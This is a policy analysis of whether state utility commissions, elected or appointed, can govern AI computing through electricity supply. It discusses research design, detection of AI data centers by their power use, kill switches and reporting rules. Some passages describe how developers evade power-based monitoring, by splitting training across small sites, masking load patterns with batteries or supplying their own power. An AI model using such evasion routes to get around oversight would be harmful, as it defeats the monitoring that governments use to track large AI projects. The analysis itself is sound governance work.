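A regression of data center capacity on whether a state elects its commissioners, with one observation per state, would be nearly worthless. It would mostly measure other differences between Georgia and Arizona, where voters elect commissioners, and Virginia and Texas, where they don't. Comparing counties on either side of a state border would be better because neighboring counties share much of their climate, terrain and access to fiber, but tax laws and other state policies would still differ.

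A researcher could deal with that by using the sellers that commissions don't regulate, such as the cooperatives and city utilities next to Georgia Power. A state tax break applies in both kinds of territory, while a commission's decisions should matter mainly in the first. The estimate would be:

Effect = (E₁ − E₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

- E₁ is new data center capacity per resident in counties where an investor-owned utility serves most customers, in a state with an elected commission.
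- E₀ is the same figure for that state's counties with cooperatives or city utilities.
- A₁ and A₀ are the matching figures for a neighboring state with an appointed commission.

As an invented example, suppose that over five years E₁ is 30 megawatts per 100,000 residents, E₀ is 20, A₁ is 25 and A₀ is 22. A plain comparison of investor-owned territories gives the elected state an advantage of 5 megawatts per 100,000 residents. The fuller comparison gives 10 minus 3, or 7, which is larger because the neighboring state was slightly more attractive for reasons unrelated to its commission.

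This method has its own weaknesses. If a strict commission pushes a project from Georgia Power to a nearby cooperative, E₁ falls and E₀ rises, so the estimate counts the project twice even though it stayed in the state. Georgia also lets some large new customers choose their supplier, so a site's territory doesn't always determine which utility serves it. Investor-owned utilities may serve the cities in one state and the suburbs in another. The researcher should check that the two kinds of county had similar growth in data centers before the AI boom, and should exclude sites that supply their own power or analyze them separately.

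Capacity is also a late and crude outcome measure. To show which link produced the effect, the study should record when each developer asked for power, when the commission ruled, when the utility connected the site and what the developer agreed to pay. The most valuable record would be a developer's shortlist, because the rejected sites would show what the company was willing to give up for speed or price. Utilities' files on overlapping requests contain part of this information, but most of it is confidential.

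It would be a mistake to use elections as an instrument for electricity prices, the way Watten and colleagues use highways as an instrument for data centers. Elections could also affect contract terms and the speed of approval, so the method could attribute the effect of a quick approval to cheap power.

### Too few states

Only nine elected commissions regulate electricity, so even a careful study would have a small sample. Georgia's 94 operating sites all face the same five commissioners, so they aren't independent tests of the effect of electing regulators. A researcher has to treat each state as roughly one observation, and one campus like Hyperion can dominate a state's total.

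The nine states that elect their commissioners are concentrated in the South and on the Plains, which also makes it hard to separate the effect of elections from that of region. Epoch AI attributes the appeal of the South and Midwest to natural gas and lighter regulation, either of which could attract a data center however a state chooses its commissioners. Comparing counties across state borders is of limited help, because a county in South Dakota may be almost surrounded by areas that also have elected commissions.

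States with appointed regulators differ greatly. Harvard's Belfer Center contrasts Texas, where legislators passed wide-ranging rules for large customers, with Virginia, where they deadlocked. These are the country's two biggest data center markets, and comparing Georgia with one rather than the other could change how much the method of choosing regulators appears to matter.

Another approach is to study states that changed how they choose regulators, but there are few of them, and other factors make the effect of the change hard to isolate. New Mexico switched to appointment shortly before the AI boom and now has one of the largest AI sites under construction, but its neighbors were gaining data centers at the same time. In Alabama, the law that gives the governor's appointees control in January 2027 also freezes base rates.

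Georgia's missed elections may be more useful, because the court case that postponed them had nothing to do with data centers. A researcher could compare the speed and terms of Georgia Power's large contracts before, during and after that gap with those of utilities in neighboring states. But there are few large contracts from before the gap, and the AI boom began in the middle of it.

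## Whether electricity supply can be used to govern AI computing

State commissions are badly placed to control AI through the electricity supply, even though AI data centers can wait years for power. Commissions can make a large project slower or more expensive, but they have no authority over what its computers do, and a developer they turn down can often build in another state or generate its own power. The electricity system is more useful for finding out who is building large AI sites than for stopping them.

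### From computing power to electrical power

Compute governance means regulating AI through access to computing capacity, or through information about it. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made an influential case for it. It is difficult to keep people away from data, algorithms and trained models, but compute is physical. The paper lists four properties that make it easier to govern:

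- detectability, because large-scale AI often needs thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of power;
- excludability, because whoever controls the hardware can keep other people from using it;
- quantifiability, because outsiders can measure and verify the amount of computing power;
- a concentrated supply chain, because a few companies dominate key steps in making AI chips.

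Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, and to influence which systems companies build and when. Much of the newer work is about how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI, and several of its proposals involve electricity.

Electricity has some of the same properties. A data center that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide, and meters measure its power use precisely. They don't measure its computing, because newer chips do more work per kilowatt-hour. But the supply of electricity isn't concentrated, since the United States has about 3,000 electric utilities and a company can also build its own power plant.

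A chokepoint is a stage of supply that users can't easily avoid and where someone can monitor or refuse them. Electricity would be a chokepoint for AI, in the full sense of letting a government limit it, only if four claims were all true:

1. Large AI sites need so much power that they are hard to hide.
2. Some public body can refuse them that power.
3. That body may refuse, or set conditions, because of concerns about AI.
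4. Refusing power in one place reduces the total amount of compute.

The first claim is mostly true. The other three are much weaker, at least for state commissions.

### Hiding a large AI site

An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, draws 700 watts. A data center with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The chips also give off a lot of heat. Few other buildings use this much power, so inspectors could visit those that do. The paper suggests inspecting every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a secret data center.

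It is harder to tell what a data center is for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, and that data centers may even be mistaken for other industrial buildings. Infrared images may help, because a busy data center can stay at nearly the same temperature all day. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes adding inspections and records from companies that supply data centers, but says that sites underwater or otherwise well hidden would likely be hard to find.

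Power use can't reveal which sites are AI data centers when they draw about one megawatt or less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that a site with 1,000 H100 chips draws about one megawatt, as do large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and that it could not be identified from its power use. The next table shows how much AI training such a site could do. It assumes that an H100 performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and that training achieves 40% of this speed.

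| Power of the site | H100 chips | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1 GW | 1 million | 7 hours | 29 days |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer could pass that threshold in under a year at a site that uses no more power than a hospital. A training run a hundred times larger is not feasible at such a site, so power monitoring can detect the largest and fastest projects but not smaller or slower ones. Each new generation of chips shortens the training time possible with a given amount of power.

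A developer could also split a large project among several sites. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. Dividing one gigawatt among a hundred 10-megawatt sites would add 8 to 30% to that number, and each site would look ordinary. The developer would have to pay for extra buildings and for fast network links, because the sites have to exchange data throughout the training run. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so that they could train AI models together.

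Splitting computing among several sites can also keep each site below the size at which a large-load tariff applies. Some tariffs therefore add up the demand of all the sites of a company and its affiliates. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission lists this among the tools for managing large customers. But a commission can only count the sites in its own state.

### Who can refuse the power

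Commissions can reject a data center's special contract or the power plants that a utility wants to build for it, but they rarely vote directly on whether it gets electricity. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers in their territory on published terms, so a developer whose contract is rejected can negotiate another one or ask for standard service.

Idaho has come closer to giving its regulators a veto. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, any new customer above 50 megawatts needs a contract approved by the state's appointed commission, according to PYMNTS's *State Utility Regulators Emerge as Key Gatekeepers for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026). The contract must not harm other customers, and the new customer must pay its share of the cost of the plants and lines it needs.

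Developers have several ways around a state commission.

| Way around the commission | Who decides instead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for connecting to the grid | Federal regulators | Orders to six grid operators in June 2026 |
| A state law that removes the commission's power | Legislature | Mississippi's law for Amazon |
| A utility the commission doesn't regulate | The utility's own board | Salt River Project, Tennessee Valley Authority |
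| Self-supply | Environmental regulators and local officials | xAI's Colossus 2 |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed it to consider rules for connecting large electricity customers. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, by ordering six regional grid operators to justify or change their terms for these customers. The Department of Energy (2026) welcomed the orders as a way to deliver "speed-to-power".

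The orders leave the states a good deal of authority, so a state commission can still reject a contract. FERC claims exclusive jurisdiction over transmission service for large loads, including the studies that determine which upgrades they need. States still regulate the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell electricity to large customers, and where data centers go, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). FERC also leaves it to the states to prevent cost shifting among retail customers.

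Georgia, Alabama and Arizona, three of the states with elected commissions, are largely unaffected because their main utilities don't belong to any of the six grid operators. FERC could still write rules for them. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC kept its broader rulemaking open for regions without such an operator.

FERC has also declined to rule that the grid operator PJM may refuse large loads it can't serve reliably. PJM's independent market monitor had asked for the ruling, with support from consumer advocates from five states, and FERC rejected the request in March 2026, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports. FERC found that the monitor hadn't shown PJM's rules to be unlawful without that power, but it did not rule out PJM ever having it.

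PJM then proposed a milder rule that would let it cut power to large customers during shortages if they hadn't brought new power plants to match their demand. In October, FERC rejected most of that plan too, because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The decision left the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

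The six grid operators filed new proposals in November. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM's proposal would study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. EPRI's *Regulatory, Policy, and Technology Trends Digest* (2026) puts connection waits in PJM at more than eight years, so a one-year review could remove much of the delay that makes electricity supply look like a chokepoint for AI computing.

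State legislatures can give commissions a veto, as Idaho's did, or take it away. In 2024, Mississippi's legislature let the utility Entergy Mississippi build power plants for Amazon's data centers without the usual advance approval from the state's elected commission. Voters could still remove the commissioners, but that wouldn't have given the commission a vote on those plants.

The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federal corporation that supplies power to Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. Like Salt River Project in Arizona, it sets its prices through its own board. The president nominates the board members, so a state commission that tried to limit AI in that region would have no control over the main power supplier.

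**Self-supply.** New Mexico's governor authorized at least one data center to build a gas-powered microgrid with no connection to the utility, according to NARUC. Senator Tom Cotton has introduced a bill that would exempt data centers fully isolated from the grid, and their power suppliers, from the Federal Power Act and some other federal energy rules. FERC has ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers that connect directly at power plants.

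Policies meant to protect households can also push developers to generate their own power. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced in January 2026 that data centers must pay more or "supply their own energy". This protects other customers from the cost of new plants, but if a data center leaves the grid, the commission can no longer use the electricity system to monitor or refuse it.

### Colossus 2

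xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimates is the largest operating AI site in the United States, has its own power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Memphis Flyer describes the plant as "behind the meter", which means that it supplies the data center without going through a utility's meter.

xAI began installing gas turbines in Southaven on August 1, 2025, without air permits, according to Earthjustice's *60 Day Notice of Intent to Sue xAI Southaven Mississippi*. The notice, which opponents of the plant sent before suing, counts at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, puts the number in use before the permit at roughly 20. Mississippi's environmental agency maintained that new federal standards didn't explicitly require permits for temporary turbines.

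On March 10, 2026, Mississippi's Environmental Quality Permit Board voted unanimously to allow 41 permanent turbines (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*). Together they can generate 1.2 gigawatts. A week earlier, at a White House event, an executive had promised that xAI would develop 1.2 gigawatts of power as the site's primary source and do the same for every additional data center.

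The civil rights organization NAACP and two other groups appealed the permit the following month. The NAACP also sued in federal court over the turbines, and the judge refused requests from xAI and the Trump administration to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* and *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

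The plant was never a secret, so the first of the four claims holds in this case. But an environmental board approved it, not Mississippi's elected utility commission. Tennessee's commission had little say either, because the alternative to the plant was grid power from Memphis's city-owned utility and the Tennessee Valley Authority.

xAI also had a strong reason not to wait for a permit. At full output, 495 megawatts could run about half a million H100s. If a year's delay costs a one-gigawatt site $7.9 billion, as estimated earlier for a company that already has its chips, waiting seven months for 495 megawatts would have cost about $2.3 billion. A regulator who wants to stop such a plant has to act before it starts running, or be able to impose a penalty of similar size.

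Other companies may not be able to copy xAI, because the wait for new turbines is long. Companies that generate their own power also still face some regulation. xAI eventually needed an air permit, and a court may still restrict its turbines. But the officials involved can only act on air pollution, and neither pollution nor electricity use indicates whether an AI model is safe.

### Whether a regulator may consider the risks of AI

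Utility law generally requires rates to be "just and reasonable" and forbids undue discrimination. A commission may treat customers differently only for reasons related to the cost or quality of service. Suppose two new customers with the same credit rating each want 500 megawatts around the clock, one to train AI models and the other to smelt aluminum. A commission can require collateral from both. If it charged the AI company more because it considered AI dangerous, the company would have a good case in court.

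The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976). The NAACP wanted FERC's predecessor to forbid employment discrimination by the utilities it regulated. The Court ruled that a duty to serve the public interest didn't authorize the agency to promote the general welfare. The agency could consider discrimination only as far as it affected the agency's job, for example if illegal hiring practices led to costs that customers shouldn't have to pay. State commissions work under their own laws, some of them broader, but a commission that refused power to a data center because of AI risk could expect the same argument.

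The ruling also suggests how the risks of AI could legitimately come up in a rate case. If a government might shut down a data center after an accident, the utility could lose the customer and leave everyone else to pay for the power plant that supplied it. In the earlier example, $833 million of a plant's cost was still unpaid after five years. If the chance of a shutdown were 2% a year, the expected loss would be about $17 million a year, and a commission could reasonably ask for more collateral to cover it. But a rich company could provide the collateral, which would protect households from the financial consequences of an accident without making an accident less likely.

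FERC decided in October that PJM's proposal might be discriminatory, even though it was meant to keep the electricity supply reliable, a central concern of electricity regulation. A rule that singled out AI for reasons unrelated to electricity would be harder to defend.

No commission decision covered in earlier sections depended on AI safety. The tariffs and contracts deal with money, timing and reliability, and none sets a condition on what a data center computes. PYMNTS, summarizing an analysis by Tech Policy Press, describes many of the most contentious questions about AI infrastructure as old questions of utility regulation, such as who should pay and whether an investment is prudent. Commissioners can cite national AI policy as a reason to approve, as Georgia's chairman did in citing national security.

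Some participants in these cases question whether regulators should promote AI at all. The consumer advocates who wanted PJM to be able to refuse data centers argued that it is not PJM's role to pursue the "continued proliferation of data centers and AI" where this conflicts with a reliable grid. But their objection was to the grid's shortage of power, so building enough new power plants would resolve it.

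A legislature could change this without asking commissioners to become experts on AI. Many utilities won't connect a new building until a local inspector has approved the wiring. Similarly, a state could forbid utilities from serving a large AI site unless the site has a safety certificate from another agency. The commission would only have to check for the certificate. The state would still need an agency able to judge AI systems, and the law would have to explicitly cover sites that supply their own power.

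### Moving to another state or country

The ten states with elected utility commissions have about 16% of US electricity sales. Suppose they would otherwise have received the same share of new compute, but refused every new data center. If 90% of that compute moved to other states, the national total of new compute would fall by 1.6%. If half of it moved, the total would fall by 8%. The 90% and one-half figures are invented, because nobody has measured how many refused data centers move.

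Whether electricity supply can be used to govern AI computing depends on what is holding back construction. If gas turbines are scarce, a developer that one state refuses can take its turbines to another, and total computing capacity hardly changes. If few places on the grid can take another gigawatt of demand, refusal has more effect, because spare capacity on a power line in Georgia is of no use in Ohio. Developers currently face both shortages.

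Many developers have already requested power for the same project in several states, so a state that refuses may be only one of several options. Regulators at NARUC's meeting felt that states were being "played off against each other" by companies seeking better terms. Refusing after a company has bought land and equipment would cost the company more, but a commission that did this without warning would also deter other investors.

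Developers can also move abroad. Kim and colleagues note that Singapore paused new data centers and later released at least 300 megawatts of capacity to projects that met standards for efficiency and clean power. Singapore thus used scarce electricity to set conditions, as an energy chokepoint would allow, but the conditions concerned energy. During the pause, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The Netherlands also temporarily stopped very large data centers while it prepared national rules.

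A moratorium on building data centers can be a stronger tool than refusing them electricity, because a data center that supplies its own electricity still needs a building permit. Georgia's House Bill 1059, introduced in January 2026, would have temporarily barred counties and cities from issuing these permits while a state commission studied the effects of data centers. Counties can impose their own moratoria, but a developer may be able to avoid them by building in a neighboring county. The governors' pauses in New York and Texas cover larger areas but are temporary.

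These measures mostly address bills, water, noise and the grid, and they treat an AI developer much like any other large data center owner. An exception is Senator Bernie Sanders's call in December 2025 for a national moratorium, which he said would give democracy a chance to catch up with AI. A national moratorium would also prevent developers from relocating within the country. But it would need an act of Congress, and a Congress willing to restrict AI could do so directly rather than through the electricity supply.

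### Power compared with chips

Restricting AI chips is a better way to limit who gets compute than restricting electricity, because a few companies dominate the chip supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the finest features on those chips. The US government already takes advantage of this concentration through export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

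| | Electricity | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | About 3,000 US utilities, plus self-supply | A few companies at key steps |
| Substitutes | Gas turbines, solar panels and batteries | Older or less capable chips |
| Can the user move it? | No, except for some generators | Yes, including by smuggling |
| What it measures | Energy used | Number and speed of processors |
| Control after the sale | Continuous | Little, for most current chips |
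| Authority to act on AI grounds | None for state commissions | Export controls, on national security grounds |

A regulator can judge a data center's computing power better from its chips than from its electricity use. If two data centers each use 100 megawatts but one has much newer chips, that one may have several times the computing power of the other. The regulator cannot tell from either measure what a company is using its computers for.

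Electricity has one real advantage as a way to govern AI computing, because a data center needs it continuously. A seller has little control over chips once a company has received them, but someone can still cut off the power years later. The equipment for this already exists in some places. Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for Oklahoma, Nebraska and parts of several neighboring states, requires many large new customers to have equipment for disconnecting them remotely, according to EPRI. The requirement is meant to protect the grid.

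NARUC's summary describes data center companies that accept "controllable load" as long as they decide how to reduce their own demand, but object to a "kill switch" that the utility operates. Cutting a data center's grid connection may not stop its computers, because many data centers have backup generators. During winter emergencies, the Department of Energy has issued orders allowing data centers to rely more heavily on those generators.

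### Refusal, delay and information

Refusing to supply electricity makes the most sense in an emergency at one known site, such as when an AI system is causing serious harm and its operator can't or won't shut it down. Relocation is less of a problem here than with a new project, because the operator can't move a gigawatt data center quickly. Cutting the power would work only if the site's own generators also stopped, and it would come too late if the model were already running somewhere else.

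A state commission is the wrong body to order that power be cut off to a dangerous AI system, since its cases take months. The Department of Energy can act much faster. It amended some of its winter orders in the middle of the night, as officials identified more generators. But its emergency authority is meant for electricity shortages, so using it for this purpose would probably require a new law.

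**Delay** needs less authority, because a commission can ask for another study or hold more hearings for ordinary reasons. Even a few months are expensive for a company with idle chips. If lawmakers were close to agreeing on safety rules, a delay might keep a large site from opening until the rules were in force.

Delaying a data center's power supply is useful only if someone uses the time, and the delay affects companies according to where they build. A careful AI developer waiting for a utility in Georgia could fall behind a less careful one with its own turbines in Mississippi. Slow approvals also encourage companies to generate their own power, so a commission that relied on delay could end up controlling fewer large sites.

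The electricity system is most useful for compute governance as a source of information, because collecting information doesn't require anyone to reject a project. Texas already requires utilities to apply uniform criteria to large customers when forecasting demand, including whether a customer controls a site, when each phase will open and what backup generation the customer plans. Such records can reveal a large project years before it starts running AI models.

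One commissioner at NARUC's meeting proposed a confidential clearinghouse, perhaps run by FERC or a grid operator, that could get information covered by companies' nondisclosure agreements and identify projects proposed in several states. It would be meant to improve demand forecasts, but it would also create something like a national register of large planned data centers. Nobody at the meeting said that work on it had begun.

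Electricity records could also help check what companies report about their compute. Suppose a company declares AI computers that draw 300 megawatts. With 14% extra for cooling and other equipment, the site should use about 342 megawatts. If the meter shows 500, the other 158 megawatts could supply about 158,000 undeclared H100s. The extra power might have an innocent use, such as running ordinary cloud servers on the same campus, but inspectors could use the discrepancy to decide where to look.

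How a data center's electricity use varies over time may reveal more about its computing than its total use does. Southwest Power Pool requires many large customers to send it live operating data, and Dominion Energy in Virginia has sorted data centers into five types by how they operate and how their demand varies. If training a model and serving users produce different patterns of electricity use, a utility might be able to tell which a site is doing. A company could disguise the pattern with batteries or by running other work at the same time.

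A utility has no meter at a site fully isolated from the grid, so its data can't reveal that site. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that policies encouraging companies to bring their own generation may make off-grid power look normal. Monitoring electricity use also depends on the utility's cooperation, which makes it less useful against a hostile government. The paper recommends using power data to complement satellite images, because a building that looks like a warehouse may use far more electricity than a warehouse would.

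### What elected commissions add

Elected commissions give voters a way to resist data centers without relying on the governor or the legislature. In most states, a governor who wants AI investment can appoint commissioners who share that goal, but a governor can't dismiss an elected commissioner for opposing a contract. If households' bills rise, they can vote against the commissioners who approve the power plants. People who want AI to develop more slowly therefore have an extra chance to stop or delay a project.

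This veto depends on how a data center affects voters' bills, however, which is a poor guide to the risks of AI. Suppose two data centers each require a plant that costs $150 million a year. One will train a dangerous model and pay $160 million a year, and the other will store medical records and pay $120 million. A commissioner who cares only about household bills should approve the first and reject the second. The companies building the most powerful AI systems are among the richest in the world, and participants in NARUC's meeting doubted that even very large financial commitments would deter them. Strict large-load tariffs weaken the veto further, because voters have less reason to oppose a data center that pays its full costs.

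Elected commissioners also lack a mandate to regulate AI. Voters choose them to oversee utilities, and even a candidate who wins by attacking AI has the same legal powers as their predecessor. An appointed commission lacks that mandate too, but a governor can coordinate its work with that of other state agencies, including any that the state creates to oversee AI.

The commissions also have no means of acting together. New Jersey's utility board told FERC that leaving the regulation of large loads to individual states wouldn't be enough, because one state's data centers can affect costs and reliability throughout PJM. The argument applies more strongly to AI, because a model trained in Louisiana can be used or misused anywhere. The nine elected commissions that regulate electricity serve different voters, and some of their states compete for the same projects.

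Commissions copy one another's tariffs, so a reporting rule could spread without a formal agreement. Elected and appointed commissions could both adopt one under powers they already have, since a utility has to know how much power a customer wants, when the customer will need it and what generators are on site. Whether anyone outside the electricity system could see the reports would depend on state law and on how much the companies managed to keep confidential.
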